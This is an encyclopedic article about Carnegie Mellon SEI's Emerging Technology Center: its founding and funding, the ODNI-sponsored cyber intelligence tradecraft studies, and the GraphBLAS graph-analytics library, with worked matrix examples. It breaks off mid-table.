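# The Emerging Technology Center at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute: Founding, Mission and Early Work

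## How the center began and what it was asked to do

The Emerging Technology Center (ETC) was a small research group inside the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a software and cybersecurity research center that Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh runs for the US Department of Defense. It became one of the institute's technical programs in 2013. Its staff looked for technologies that had just become workable, built prototypes with them and tried to get defense and intelligence agencies to use the results. In 2021 the SEI founded an AI Division that drew on this work. Nearly everything public about the ETC comes from the SEI or Carnegie Mellon, and it covers the center's goals more fully than how well the center met them.

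### Why the Pentagon has a software institute

The SEI is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a nonprofit research organization that a university or company runs under a long-term contract with a government sponsor. Under the terms listed in *Carnegie Mellon University Software Engineering Institute (SEI) Overview* (Ward, 2017), an FFRDC must meet a need that neither government staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. It gets access to people, facilities, and sensitive and proprietary data that an ordinary contractor would not get. In return, federal acquisition rules require it to work in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. The sponsor reviews the arrangement every five years.

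Some of these centers do policy studies, some help the government engineer and integrate large systems, and some, including the SEI, do research and development. The SEI is one of the smaller ones. The Pentagon limits how many staff-years of technical work its FFRDCs can do. For fiscal 2017, it initially allotted 195 of 5,750 staff-years to the SEI and 1,940 to MITRE, which manages several centers.

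The case for a center devoted to software goes back to the early 1980s. *A Technical History of the SEI* (Druffel, 2017) gives the fullest account, though Larry Druffel has a stake in the story, having directed the institute from 1986 to 1996. Defense officials had come to see that software held their weapon systems together, but also that it often delayed those systems or made them fail. The military had once led the world in applying computers but lost that lead during the 1970s. Much of its code was in assembly language or in languages used by only one service, so its programmers could not use newer tools. When the Defense Department set about developing a common language, Ada, it found it had few people with the right skills. The existing federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) had some software staff, but they specialized in fields such as space, radar and logistics.

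A joint task force therefore proposed a software institute in 1982. Resistance to a new FFRDC threatened the larger software program around it, and the department convened a panel of industry and university leaders, who strongly supported the institute. Seven universities or consortia bid. Carnegie Mellon won in December 1984, with a first five-year contract worth $100 million.

The institute's original purpose bears directly on the ETC. The task force wanted 60 percent of the institute's core effort to go to "transition", the SEI's word for getting a research result into use by an agency, a company or a standards body. Another 20 percent was to go to direct help for defense programs, and 10 percent each to research and education. The reasoning was that program managers and their contractors would not adopt a new technology until it had training, commercial tools and support, so a good published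 result could go unused indefinitely. According to Druffel, Bob Kent, who chaired the selection board, recalled that the transition plan decided the matter for the Deputy Secretary of Defense.

The problem remained when the ETC appeared. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012), a document that explains a research budget request, says that private investment had produced rapid advances in information technology but that their transition to military use was "often very slow". The department needed ways to discover emerging technologies, judge whether they fitted its needs and test them under its own conditions. The passage justifies a neighboring project, the Software Producibility Initiative, and does not mention the ETC, but it fairly describes, from the Defense Department's side as the customer, the gap the center went on to work in.

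### From Innovation Center to Emerging Technology Center

The ETC has no single clear founding date. Its later director, Matt Gaston, joined the SEI in 2011, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Announces Establishment of AI Division, Names Director* (2021). In 2012, government representatives asked the SEI Innovation Center to study how organizations practice cyber intelligence, the collection and analysis of information about what actors in cyberspace can do, intend to do and are doing. This account comes from the notes to an SEI podcast in which staff members Troy Townsend and Jay McAllister discussed their findings.

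The new name came into use the next year. The Software Engineering Institute's *2015 SEI Year in Review* dates the ETC to 2013, when it joined two larger units, the Software Solutions Division and the CERT Division (which handles cybersecurity). In a review of 2013 for the institute's blog, SEI researcher Douglas Schmidt likewise called the ETC the institute's newest program and highlighted its research on a software library for computers that combine different kinds of processors. Eric Werner, who led that project, had described it in a podcast that the Software Engineering Institute (2013) released on October 17.

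The Innovation Center was almost certainly the ETC under an earlier name, but no source states this outright, and the inference rests on shared staff and projects. McAllister is one link. About two years after the Innovation Center podcast, McAllister and Ludwick (2015) gave their affiliation as the SEI Emerging Technology Center in *Advancing Cyber Intelligence Practices Through the SEI's Consortium*. The other link is MPICT's August 2014 notice, *Cyber Intelligence Research Consortium* (2014), which credits the ETC with "more than two years" of cyber intelligence research. There is no evidence that the ETC name was in use two years earlier, so the figure makes sense only if it includes the Innovation Center's work.

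A speaker biography, RSA Conference's *Jeremy Strozer*, places Strozer at the SEI's "Cyber Innovation Center", where he was building a cyber intelligence pilot with private companies. This sounds like the same project. The word "Cyber" might come from an older name for the Innovation Center, the name of a team within it, or a mistake. The biography is undated, so the order of events remains unclear.

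In 2013, when the ETC was new, Kevin Fall joined the institute as deputy director and chief technology officer. Schmidt lists his aims as a better and more cohesive research program, more collaboration with academics at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere, and easier access to the SEI's work. The Pentagon was also rearranging the institute's research budget. It is unclear whether either change influenced the decision to make the ETC a program of its own.

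### The director

Gaston came to the SEI from defense and intelligence, the fields the center would serve. According to the Software Engineering Institute's *Matt Gaston, Ph.D*, he served in the US Air Force and spent ten years at the National Security Agency, where he was technical director of the Advanced Analysis Laboratory. He then moved to industry as research director of Viz, a business area of General Dynamics C4 Systems, and ran research for its Battle Management System Division. He has a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Notre Dame and a master's and doctorate in computer science from the University of Maryland Baltimore County. He has published on complex networks, machine learning, multi-agent systems and operations research.

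According to his biography, while at Viz Gaston sat on the external advisory board of the Network Grand Challenge, a Sandia National Laboratory project to find new techniques and new kinds of computing for analyzing very large networks. The applications included cybersecurity and stopping the spread of weapons. Two of the ETC's first projects, on cyber intelligence and on computing over large graphs, were on closely related subjects. The cyber intelligence study began with a request from government, however, so the overlap doesn't show that Gaston brought the agenda with him.

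Gaston was still director in 2017. The leadership chart in Ward's slides from that year puts the ETC on the same level as the two divisions. The chart lists a director, a deputy director and a chief scientist for each division, but only Gaston for the ETC.

### "Recently possible"

The ETC's stated mission was to prepare government organizations to make full use of technologies that are changing the world. Gaston was more specific in the *Year in Review*, where he said the center was looking at "recently possible" technologies and "making those things practical". His examples included 3D printing, autonomy and the fast processing of huge amounts of data.

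The phrase covers techniques that work in a laboratory or at an internet company but that nobody has yet shown to work on a government problem. It excludes basic science, which is left to universities, and mature products, which an agency can buy without help from a research center.

The center started with a handful of staff and a mandate to help the government make use of innovation. By 2015 it occupied part of the second floor of Carnegie Mellon's Collaborative Innovation Center. That year, staff taught a predictive analytics course they had developed for a government customer and advised an interagency working group on cyber operations research. They also ran events for members of a cyber intelligence consortium, continued work on the graph library, and proposed a 3D printing project that would use interchangeable modules, as software engineers do, to make custom objects faster.

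All of this had to fit the strategy of the parent institute, which the SEI sums up as "create, apply, amplify." "Create" covers research and prototypes, as well as finding emerging or underused technologies and adding value to them, which closely matches the ETC's role. "Apply" means trying the result on a real government or commercial problem with an early adopter. The trial shows whether the technology works, and the researchers use what they learn in the next version. "Amplify" means passing the work on to others through courses, publications, licenses, certifications and similar means. An FFRDC depends on that last step more than a company would. The SEI's founders meant it to stay close to defense projects without competing with defense contractors, so someone else eventually has to take over the work.

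A project that ETC staff began in October 2015 is an example of the intended sequence. It dealt with dynamic network defense, the idea that a network is harder to attack if it keeps changing. A defender might switch between internet addresses so that an attacker's map of the network becomes outdated, force regular password changes, or keep redundant copies of data to check and restore from. Researchers had been developing these techniques separately, and some could conflict when combined. Andrew Mellinger's team at the ETC set out to find which techniques conflicted and which made others more effective, and to build a reference implementation, a working version that others could use as a standard for judging their own.

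The design spread services across the network so that losing one part would not bring down the rest, and it kept a person involved in the decisions. The team had started with a "walking skeleton", a tiny version of the system that performs one small function from end to end, and planned to run the project through 2017 with researchers from Carnegie Mellon and the Florida Institute of Technology. So the ETC would mainly make other people's defenses work together in a form that government customers could use and extend, and would invent few itself. The *Year in Review* describes the project at its start, so it gives the plan but no results.

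### Where the money came from

Two kinds of money pay for the SEI. Line funding is a sum that the defense budget gives the institute directly for research. The rest comes from agencies and companies that pay for particular pieces of work. In fiscal 2015, according to the Software Engineering Institute, 51 percent of its funding came from the Department of Defense, 44 percent from other federal bodies and 5 percent from outside the federal government. Ward's projection for fiscal 2017 has similar proportions and adds the amounts:

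| Source, fiscal 2017 (projected) | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defense line funding | $18.8 million | 12% |
| Other defense work | $60.5 million | 40% |
| Other federal agencies | $65.3 million | 44% |
| Commercial work and training | $6.0 million | 4% |

Line funding was about an eighth of the total. The largest paying customers were the Department of Homeland Security, at roughly $50 million across its offices, and the Air Force, at $23.5 million. The intelligence agencies, which the ETC particularly wanted to reach, paid much less. IARPA, their research funding agency, paid $2.3 million, the CIA $1.5 million and the NSA $0.5 million.

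A change in how the SEI divided the research money from its budget line probably helped a newcomer like the ETC. In fiscal 2011 the budget exhibits still split the money among established programs, with $13.7 million for one of them and $4.8 million for the one that housed CERT. From fiscal 2012, the SEI pooled the money and made its researchers compete for it, as a Pentagon review had recommended in 2010. A group with no allotment of its own could now bid, and the ETC seems to have done so. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013) includes, among the SEI's plans for fiscal 2013, prototypes for graph analytics (computing over points and the links between them) on mixed high-performance hardware. This plan closely matches the library that Werner's team was building.

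In the same exhibit, the request for the SEI's existing research project falls from $22.7 million in fiscal 2013 to $11.7 million in fiscal 2014. A companion exhibit from the Office of the Secretary of Defense lists $11.1 million for a new budget line, SEI Applied Research, which brings the total to almost exactly the old figure. (These are requests, and Congress can appropriate something different.) The department gave the new line a different purpose, describing it as a "pivot toward more fundamental research", which it hoped would draw in academics and top researchers.

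The line had room for the center, though the timing seemed awkward for one meant to make things practical soon. One of the line's four main themes was cyber tradecraft and analytics, and the plans also allowed for broad investigation of emerging areas of software and computer science. Researchers had to compete here too, under the "Heilmeier" criteria, blunt questions named after a former Pentagon research director, such as what is new in the approach and who will care if it succeeds.

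The institute's wider position was secure. In July 2015 the Department of Defense renewed Carnegie Mellon's contract to run the SEI for five years, with an option for five more. Lynch reports in *CMU's Software Engineering Institute Contract Renewed by Department of Defense* that the overall ceiling was $1.73 billion. This is the most the government may spend under the contract, not an amount it has promised to spend. Over the full ten years, it averages $173 million a year, somewhat more than the institute expected to take in for 2017.

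None of these figures shows the ETC separately, and the SEI's published accounts give no budget for it. The graph work was apparently line-funded, while the course and several other projects in 2015 were for government customers. The center evidently used both kinds of money, but the proportions are unknown.

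## The study of how organizations practice cyber intelligence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, funded the center's cyber intelligence work from the start through a study called the Cyber Intelligence Tradecraft Project. "Tradecraft" is the intelligence agencies' word for the skills and methods of intelligence work. The sponsor within ODNI was the National Intelligence Manager for Cyber, the official responsible for intelligence on cyber threats. Troy Townsend led the SEI team, which included Jay McAllister and Melissa Ludwick.

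Government representatives made the request in 2012, but the idea seems to be a year older. Red Sky Alliance's *The Perfect Method of Warfare* describes its author's work on the project in 2011 with Rick Ledgett, the first person to hold the ODNI post. The author appears to be Terry Roberts, then an executive director at the SEI. That September, Roberts helped edit Fast, Johnson and Schaeffer's *Cyber Intelligence* (2011), a paper for an association of intelligence and security professionals whose subtitle calls the field "an emerging discipline". Informal talks in 2011 and a formal request in 2012 would fit both dates.

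The project aimed to find out how government, industry and universities practiced cyber intelligence. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) said companies would learn methods government had developed, and agencies would learn from industry's tools and more efficient processes. Where both sides struggled, SEI staff could build prototypes for everyone in the program. But the three deliverables Ludwick and McAllister listed in a January 2015 webinar were all documents: a summary of findings, a set of how-to guides for analysts and a white paper on the skills analysts need.

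### Participants and interviews

Accounts differ on how many organizations took part. GovLoop's *SEI Unveils their findings in the Cyber Intelligence Tradecraft Project*, which reported the release of the summary, counts six government agencies and 20 organizations from industry and universities, or 26. By September 2013, Townsend and Ludwick (2013), in *Cyber Intelligence Workforce*, counted six agencies and "25+" others, or at least 31. Ludwick and McAllister later gave a total of 30. The team probably kept interviewing after it wrote the summary, and the figure of 30 is probably rounded.

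The private participants included financial, legal, health care and retail organizations. The team held "baseline sessions" with the participants about their methods, technology, processes and training, then used its expert judgment to combine the answers. Townsend and Ludwick stressed that the work had involved "lots of prodding, poking, and reading between the lines" and was not an online survey. This approach probably got them franker answers than a questionnaire would have, but it also means that another team could have drawn different conclusions from the same answers.

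### The analytic framework

The team organized the interviews around a framework that divides cyber intelligence into five kinds of work. To see how they fit together, suppose a hospital group receives a warning that criminals are breaking into hospitals through software that a supplier uses to maintain scanning machines remotely.

The analyst starts with environmental context, meaning what the organization owns, does and depends on. This includes technical details, such as whether the group uses this software, on which machines, and who can log in. It also includes business matters, and here the group is about to buy a chain of clinics that use the same supplier.

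The next step is data gathering. McAllister's 2014 poster on the framework emphasizes asking the right questions to get the right data in the right amount. The hospital analyst needs login records from the scanners, the supplier's account of events and reports from other hospitals, but can leave most of the network's other records until later.

Technical analysis establishes what happened and how. The team called it functional analysis in 2013, microanalysis by 2014 and threat analysis in 2019. The records show that somebody used a technician's password at 3 a.m. to connect to one scanner from an internet address listed in the warning. Staff disconnect the machine and change the password. A security team might stop there. Townsend and Ludwick summed up cybersecurity as finding the threat, fixing the vulnerability and moving on.

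Strategic analysis, or macroanalysis, deals with "who" and "why". The analyst compares the break-in with profiles of known criminal groups and finds one that steals patient records from hospitals during mergers, when managers will pay to avoid bad publicity. The clinics are therefore a likely next target, and there is still time to protect them.

The last part is reporting and feedback. Technical staff get an address to block, while executives get one page of choices, such as keeping the clinics' network separate until the supplier fixes its software, and what the delay would cost. One executive asks whether any patient records have already been stolen, so the analyst goes back to gather more data.

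The team wanted its framework to allow for this kind of return. The intelligence agencies' traditional cycle runs from planning through collection and analysis to distribution and evaluation. In 2013 the team considered it too linear. By 2014 the team's own diagram put "analytical acumen", the analyst's skill and judgment, at the center, where it interacted with all the other parts.

*Cyber Intelligence* (Allen and McAllister, 2015) also offers a formula for ranking threats by priority: "Threat = Potential + Impact + Exposure". Potential covers the attacker's capability and intent, impact is the harm to the target's operations and strategic interests, and exposure covers weaknesses in the target's people and technology. The threat to the clinics would rank high on all three, because the criminals are capable and motivated, the theft of records would be damaging, and the clinics use the same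 vulnerable software. The formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation, because the ratings are low, medium and high.

### What the team found

The main finding was that the most effective organizations balanced defending their own networks with looking beyond them for strategic insight. The summary described these organizations as "pockets of excellence", which implies that most participants were not doing this well. Organizations need both because they can clean up after each break-in without learning who is behind it or what they want, and may understand their enemies well while leaving their own networks vulnerable.

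Some participants bluntly admitted problems in the interviews. Allen and McAllister quote a government participant who treated every threat as high priority, and so effectively had no priorities. Someone in the financial sector, asked where decision makers generally got their cyber intelligence, answered "CNN." An energy company's representative called its data collection "an absolute mess", and an energy participant replied "We don't" when the team asked how organizations demonstrated a return on their investment.

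Agencies also differed enormously in how long they took to report, as the figures that Allen and McAllister give for four of them show:

| Agency | Urgent report | Normal report | Strategic report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–4 hours | 1 day | 1 month |
| 2 | 1 day | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| 3 | 1 day | 3 months | 6–18 months |
| 4 | 2 hours | 8 hours | 5 days |

The slowest agency took longer to produce a normal report than the fastest took to produce a strategic one, though the two may have defined "strategic" differently. The summary listed the lack of a common vocabulary as a problem, along with data hoarding, poor information sharing and uncertainty about where a cyber intelligence team belongs in an organization.

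These complaints are believable partly because they embarrass the people who made them. The main finding has weaker support. Townsend and Ludwick acknowledged that they had not independently verified what participants told them, and that the organizations that agreed to take part were not a representative sample. They described the result as a snapshot and warned against using it as a scorecard.

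The team judged how effective organizations were from the interviews and did not measure results such as how many break-ins an organization suffered, how fast it noticed them or what they cost. The team had also defined cyber intelligence from the outset as including the prediction of an adversary's intentions, so an organization that never looked beyond its own network could hardly have been judged effective. Wealth may also explain some of the pattern, since an organization that can afford strategic analysts can usually afford better defenses. The advice to balance the two kinds of work is sensible, but the team did not test whether following it makes an organization safer.

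### Analysts and their training

The project also covered analysts and the training available to them. Townsend and Ludwick list analysts with degrees in Latin, philosophy, sociology and computer science, and with earlier jobs in military intelligence, at think tanks and on help desks. This variety caused problems, as employers wrote unrealistic job descriptions and colleagues from technical and intelligence backgrounds worked in different cultures.

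To find out what a good analyst needs, the team held a workshop where participants completed sentences such as "A good analyst can…". It then compared the list of skills from the workshop with about 150 courses, training programs and certifications. These covered little more than half the list, and no academic program had the ideal mix of technical and non-technical classes. Universities also found it hard to teach with current tools and data on current threats.

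The "half" figure depends on a wish list, and employers' wish lists tend to be long. The team also searched mainly online and looked at no classified courses, so it probably missed some of what the intelligence agencies teach their own staff. Still, it found so few programs specifically in cyber intelligence that it had to widen the search to cybersecurity and intelligence studies, and that shortage doesn't depend on the wish list. McAllister later taught a graduate course in cyber intelligence at Carnegie Mellon, according to RSA Conference's *Jay McAllister*.

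Townsend and Ludwick advised employers to hire partly for traits that are hard to teach, such as liking puzzles and wanting to know why something is happening, and then to train people in the skills they lack. They also recommended apprenticeships and classes built around realistic scenarios.

### The Cyber Intelligence Research Consortium

In June 2014 the SEI turned the project into the Cyber Intelligence Research Consortium, a paid membership group with McAllister as technical lead. Its members came from government, energy, banking, defense contracting and universities. In the announcement, which MPICT reprinted, McAllister said that many organizations were working without "a research-verified set of practices". The Tradecraft Project had not supplied one either, since its team had observed practices without testing them.

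Members got anonymized research into the threats they faced, workshops, how-to guides, regular newsletters and an annual program that a steering committee helped to set. One of the more concrete products was a template for grading an intelligence report, based on the team's research and on the intelligence agencies' official standards for analysis. A report could earn 17 points:

| Criterion | Points |
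|---|---|
| Sound analytic methods, such as describing the reliability of sources and separating assumptions from judgments | 7 |
| Objectivity, including attention to contrary evidence | 4 |
| Use of all available sources | 3 |
| Independence from political considerations | 2 |
| Timeliness | 1 |

A report with sixteen or more points earned an A, and one with nine or fewer earned an F. Managers could use the template as a common way to discuss reports that they had found hard to compare. But the scores covered only how analysts reached and presented their judgments. A report could get full marks and turn out to be wrong, and a late one could lose its single point for timeliness and still get an A. The SEI (2015) promised a copy of the guide to everyone who took part in the webinar, so it could reach people outside the Consortium.

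Ludwick and McAllister presented a second template, for assessing analysts. An analyst would work through a fictitious and deliberately messy threat, and the assessor would look at how well the analyst covered the attacker's potential, the impact and the target's exposure.

The Consortium tried out the scenario idea on a larger scale in July 2015 with a two-day crisis simulation in Pittsburgh. Participants came from government, the military and companies including American Express and the bank PNC. According to the Software Engineering Institute, they had to find the source of a biological terror threat and write an assessment putting it in context for decision makers.

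People with intelligence backgrounds tried to identify the attackers and work out how events were connected. Those with technical backgrounds took apart a software tool the fictional terrorists had made and examined evidence from "field agents". Two participants carried information between the groups. This division closely followed the framework's split between technical and strategic analysis, and the liaisons addressed the cultural gap the workforce research had described.

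The ETC produced the intelligence documents for the exercise, while teams from the SEI's CERT Division built the simulated networks, wrote custom malicious software and supplied network traffic to analyze. Other colleagues helped with briefing videos. McAllister called the event a great success, but the SEI's account gives no scores and doesn't compare participants' performance before and after, so it is hard to know how much they learned. Paul Nielsen, the institute's director, hoped the exercise would be the first of a series.

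### The 2019 follow-up

ODNI later commissioned a second study, which suggests that it had found the first one useful. The ETC called for participants in November 2017, according to Intelligence Community News' *SEI seeks participants for ODNI-sponsored cyber intelligence study* (2017). Jared Ettinger led the work. According to his report, *Cyber Intelligence Tradecraft Report* (2019), the team interviewed 32 US organizations for two to four hours each and assessed them on 33 factors, such as whether an organization knew which of its people and systems attackers could reach.

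Defense Daily's *Cyber Intelligence Report Outlines Best Practices and Biggest Challenges* cites more than 2,000 reported practices. Ettinger's exact figure, 2,268, includes challenges as well as best practices. The team sorted these items into 78 themes.

The second study was more systematic than the first, though Ettinger still called its ratings informal. An organization was "high-performing" on a factor if it met every criterion and "almost high-performing" if it missed one. Meeting one or two criteria counted as "getting started", and meeting none as "low performing". Taken literally, the scale has no label for an organization that meets three out of five criteria.

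Ettinger concluded that cyber intelligence practice had improved since 2013 but was still not strong enough. The clearest change was that many organizations had begun using machine learning to help analysts collect and analyze data and write reports, and "human-machine teaming" was now central to the framework. But the gap between people trained in intelligence analysis and people trained in security and computing was widening. Departments still kept their data separate, and Ettinger still had to urge organizations to distinguish cyber intelligence from cybersecurity. Daigle (2019) reported in *Cyberintelligence lapses in many orgs due to time, personnel, and funding shortages* that many organizations lacked the staff, time and money to build a team.

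The team also changed its mind about the traditional intelligence cycle. Some of the strongest performers used frameworks modeled on it, and Ettinger now considered it an acceptable approach that need not be linear. Organizations could evidently do well without the SEI's own framework, and having an established program with good people and technology may have mattered more than the choice of framework.

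The comparison with 2013 is loose because Ettinger's team had updated the questions, refined the criteria for high performance and studied a new set of participants. Differences between the two studies could therefore come from who answered or how the team judged them. The evidence that the same complaints persisted is somewhat stronger than the evidence of general improvement, because participants in both rounds described these problems from their own experience.

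A practitioner writing in OODA Loop's *Professionalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence* called the report a fantastic resource that would shape the firm's advice to clients, but thought it too long for executives. The Red Sky Alliance writer, who helped run the original project, credits it with eventually leading to the mission statement of ODNI's cyber office and, later, that of the government's center for integrating intelligence on cyber threats. This recollection may overstate the project's part in a change that many people were working on.

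## The software library for analyzing large graphs

While some ETC staff interviewed analysts, others worked on the computing behind this kind of analysis. To find out which machines an intruder could reach from a compromised computer, a defender treats the network as a graph, with computers as its points, and follows the links outward from that computer. Intelligence analysts do much the same with people and their contacts, and military planners with depots and the routes between them.

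### Why graph programs were hard to reuse

Following links quickly is difficult when there are billions of them. Processors work best when they read data in order, but a point's neighbors may be scattered across the computer's memory. In *Graphs, Matrices, and the GraphBLAS*, Kepner, Bader and colleagues (2015) compared this with arithmetic on dense matrices, which are grids of numbers with few zeros. Good programs for dense matrices reach more than 80 percent of a processor's peak speed. Graph programs typically wait for memory, and very few use even 80 percent of the rate at which memory can supply data.

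Programmers could recover some of the lost speed by tailoring their code to one machine, but the machines were changing. In a Software Engineering Institute podcast, Eric Werner and Scott McMillan of the ETC discussed the move to computers that combine ordinary processors with others, such as graphics processors, that perform many simple operations at once. Each new design needed its own versions of well-known algorithms, and the programmers who wrote them had to understand both the algorithms and the hardware.

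The ETC project, which McMillan was leading by 2015, aimed to divide this work between graph specialists, who would write each algorithm once using a small set of standard operations, and hardware specialists, who would write fast versions of those operations for each kind of machine. According to Schmidt, the library was also meant to help developers build systems that used less power.

Numerical computing had worked this way for decades. In 1979, according to Berkeley Lab's *Download GraphBLAS Implementations*, researchers released the Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms (BLAS), a library of routines for common vector and matrix operations. Chip makers tuned the routines for their hardware, and programs that used them ran faster without changes. The ETC could use the same approach because a graph can be written as a matrix.

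### Searching a graph with a matrix

Take five points with the links 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 3→4 and 4→5. The matrix A has a row and a column for each point, and a 1 wherever the row's point links to the column's point:

| From / to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

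A search from point 1 starts with the vector f = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which has a 1 for each point the search is currently at. To take one step, the program computes Aᵀf, where Aᵀ is the matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Ordinary matrix multiplication multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the results. Here "and" replaces multiplication and "or" replaces addition, because the search reaches a point if it is at some other point *and* that point links to it.

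The first step gives (0, 1, 1, 0, 0), or points 2 and 3. In the second step, the entry for point 4 combines column 4 of the matrix with the current vector:

(0 and 0) or (1 and 1) or (1 and 1) or (0 and 0) or (0 and 0) = 1

Both 2 and 3 lead to point 4, but "or" records it only once. Ordinary addition would have given 2, the number of routes.

| Step | Current points | Already visited | New points |
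|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none |

The search ends when a step finds no new points. A point's distance from the start, in links, is the number of the step that found it, so point 5 is three links away.

The program uses the list of visited points as a mask, which stops it from writing results for those points. The mask makes no difference in this graph, which has no loops. Without the mask, if there were an extra link from 4 back to 2, the third step would find 2 again as well as 5, and the search would go around the loop forever.

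In *Graph Processing using GraphBLAS*, McMillan (2023) writes the whole algorithm in six lines of notation, none of which depends on the type of processor. The library also has to store the matrix compactly. One test graph, made from Twitter data, has about 62 million points and 1.5 billion links. Its full matrix would have nearly four quadrillion cells, almost all of them zero, so the library stores only the nonzero cells. A matrix with so few nonzero cells is called sparse.

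### From searching to shortest paths

Each link can also have a weight, such as travel time in minutes: 4 for 1→2, 1 for 1→3, 1 for 2→4, 2 for 3→4 and 3 for 4→5. To find the quickest routes from point 1, the program keeps the same matrix step but changes the two operations. It replaces "and" with "plus", because the times along a route add up, and "or" with "minimum", because only the quickest route matters. A missing link has an infinite weight.

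| Best cost so far | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| After step 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| After step 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | ∞ |
| After step 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

In step 2, the route to point 4 has length 4 + 1 = 5 through point 2 and 1 + 2 = 3 through point 3, so the program keeps 3. The shortest route to point 5 is therefore 1→3→4→5, with length 6. This time the program compares each new length with the old one and keeps the smaller, rather than masking visited points, because a route with more links can still be shorter.

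The two calculations are the same except for their values and operations. Mathematicians call such a system of values and operations a semiring. It consists of a set of values, an "addition" ⊕, a "multiplication" ⊗, and two special values that act as zero and one:

| | Search | Shortest path | Ordinary arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | false, true | numbers and ∞ | numbers |
| ⊕ | or | minimum | + |
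| ⊗ | and | + | × |
| "Zero" | false | ∞ | 0 |
| "One" | true | 0 | 1 |

The operations must obey a few rules. The order and grouping of additions make no difference, and neither does the grouping of multiplications. Adding "zero" or multiplying by "one" changes nothing, and multiplying by "zero" always gives "zero". Multiplication distributes over addition, so a ⊗ (b ⊕ c) = (a ⊗ b) ⊕ (a ⊗ c), and likewise with a on the right.

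These rules save work. Suppose two routes lead to point 4, with travel times of 5 and 3, and both continue to point 5 for another 3. The distributive rule lets the program drop the slower route at point 4 and extend only the faster one, which gives the same result as extending both and comparing 8 with 6. Because the order of additions doesn't matter, several processors can each handle some of the links and combine their results at the end.

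### GraphBLAS and the SEI's part in it

This approach predates the SEI's work. *Mathematical Foundations of the GraphBLAS* (Kepner, Aaltonen and colleagues, 2016) traces the link between graphs and matrices to work by Dénes Kőnig in 1931. The approach became practical for large graphs once programmers had efficient ways to handle sparse matrices. Aydın Buluç built one of the main forerunners, the Combinatorial BLAS library, for a doctorate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, under John Gilbert. Gilbert and Jeremy Kepner of MIT edited a book on the subject in 2011.

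Tim Mattson of Intel started the push for a shared standard. In 2012 Intel opened a research center for big data at MIT, and Mattson began gathering researchers who had worked on fast graph analysis, including Buluç, Gilbert and Kepner. This led to GraphBLAS (Graph Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms), a specification that anyone can implement. It lists a set of operations and defines exactly what each must do.

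In their 2015 paper, Kepner and colleagues argued for standardizing only these basic operations because they thought it was too early to agree on a full library of graph algorithms. But if each new research group invented its own building blocks, they argued, chip makers would not know which to support. They also expected a small set of operations to save effort, and cited earlier work, led by Kepner, in which complex analyses had taken about a fiftieth of the effort of other approaches. Such a ratio depends heavily on what is being compared.

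That paper had six authors, none from the SEI. McMillan co-wrote the 2016 paper on the mathematics with 15 others, and later helped write the project's specification for the C programming language. The first version of the specification came out in 2017. *GraphBLAS* (Davis, 2022) lists McMillan on the five-person committee for the C specification, alongside members from Intel, IBM, Berkeley Lab and the University of California, Berkeley, but not on the project's steering committee. The SEI was thus an important contributor to a project that others had started and led.

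GraphBLAS accepts pairs of operations that break some of the semiring rules, including the distributive law, as Jananthan, Kepner and colleagues note in *GraphBLAS Mathematical Opportunities* (2025). This gives programmers more freedom, but they can no longer assume that rearranging a calculation will leave the answer unchanged.

### The SEI's own library

The ETC team wrote its software, the GraphBLAS Template Library (GBTL), in C++. The public code repository, the Software Engineering Institute's *GraphBLAS Template Library (GBTL)* (2015), dates from October 2015. *GBTL-CUDA* (Zalewski, McMillan and colleagues, 2016) presents a version for graphics processors that the team developed with Andrew Lumsdaine's group at Indiana University. CUDA is the chip maker Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors.

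The standard operations could have formed an extra layer that slowed everything down. In the 2016 paper, Kepner and colleagues ran six operations on random graphs, first through GBTL's GraphBLAS interface and then by calling the underlying graphics code directly. They averaged 16 runs and found only a small difference. The layer therefore added little delay, but the test could not show whether the code underneath was fast. That code apparently had plenty of room for improvement, since researchers elsewhere later built a GraphBLAS library for graphics processors that was on average at least ten times faster than GBTL.

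The Software Engineering Institute reported in 2015 that the project's growing collection of algorithms let programmers do the same work with less code, but it gave no line counts. It listed many defense uses for graph analysis but named no agency that had adopted the library.

McMillan also worked with Carnegie Mellon researchers on new matrix methods. *Spiral/AIML*, a poster (McMillan 2019), gives a formula for counting triangles, which are groups of three points that all link to one another. Analysts use triangles to find close-knit groups. If every link runs both ways, the number of triangles is one-sixth of the sum of the diagonal of A³, where A is the graph's adjacency matrix. The diagonal counts three-step walks that end where they began, and each triangle produces six of them because a walk can start at any of three points and go in either direction. Computing all of A³ would be wasteful,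 so the researchers used the formula to derive a family of faster algorithms and pick the best for each case. Their work earned an honorable mention in the 2017 Graph Challenge, a competition for fast graph programs. They were finalists in 2018 and champions in 2019.

### What the approach costs in speed

The best public measurements come from another GraphBLAS library, SuiteSparse, by Tim Davis of Texas A&M University. Szárnyas, Bader and colleagues (2021), in *LAGraph*, a paper that McMillan co-wrote, ran six algorithms on it and compared them with the GAP benchmark, a set of highly tuned programs. Both ran on the same 20-core machine without graphics processors. These are the times in seconds for two of the five test graphs:

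| Task | Twitter, GAP | Twitter, GraphBLAS | Roads, GAP | Roads, GraphBLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
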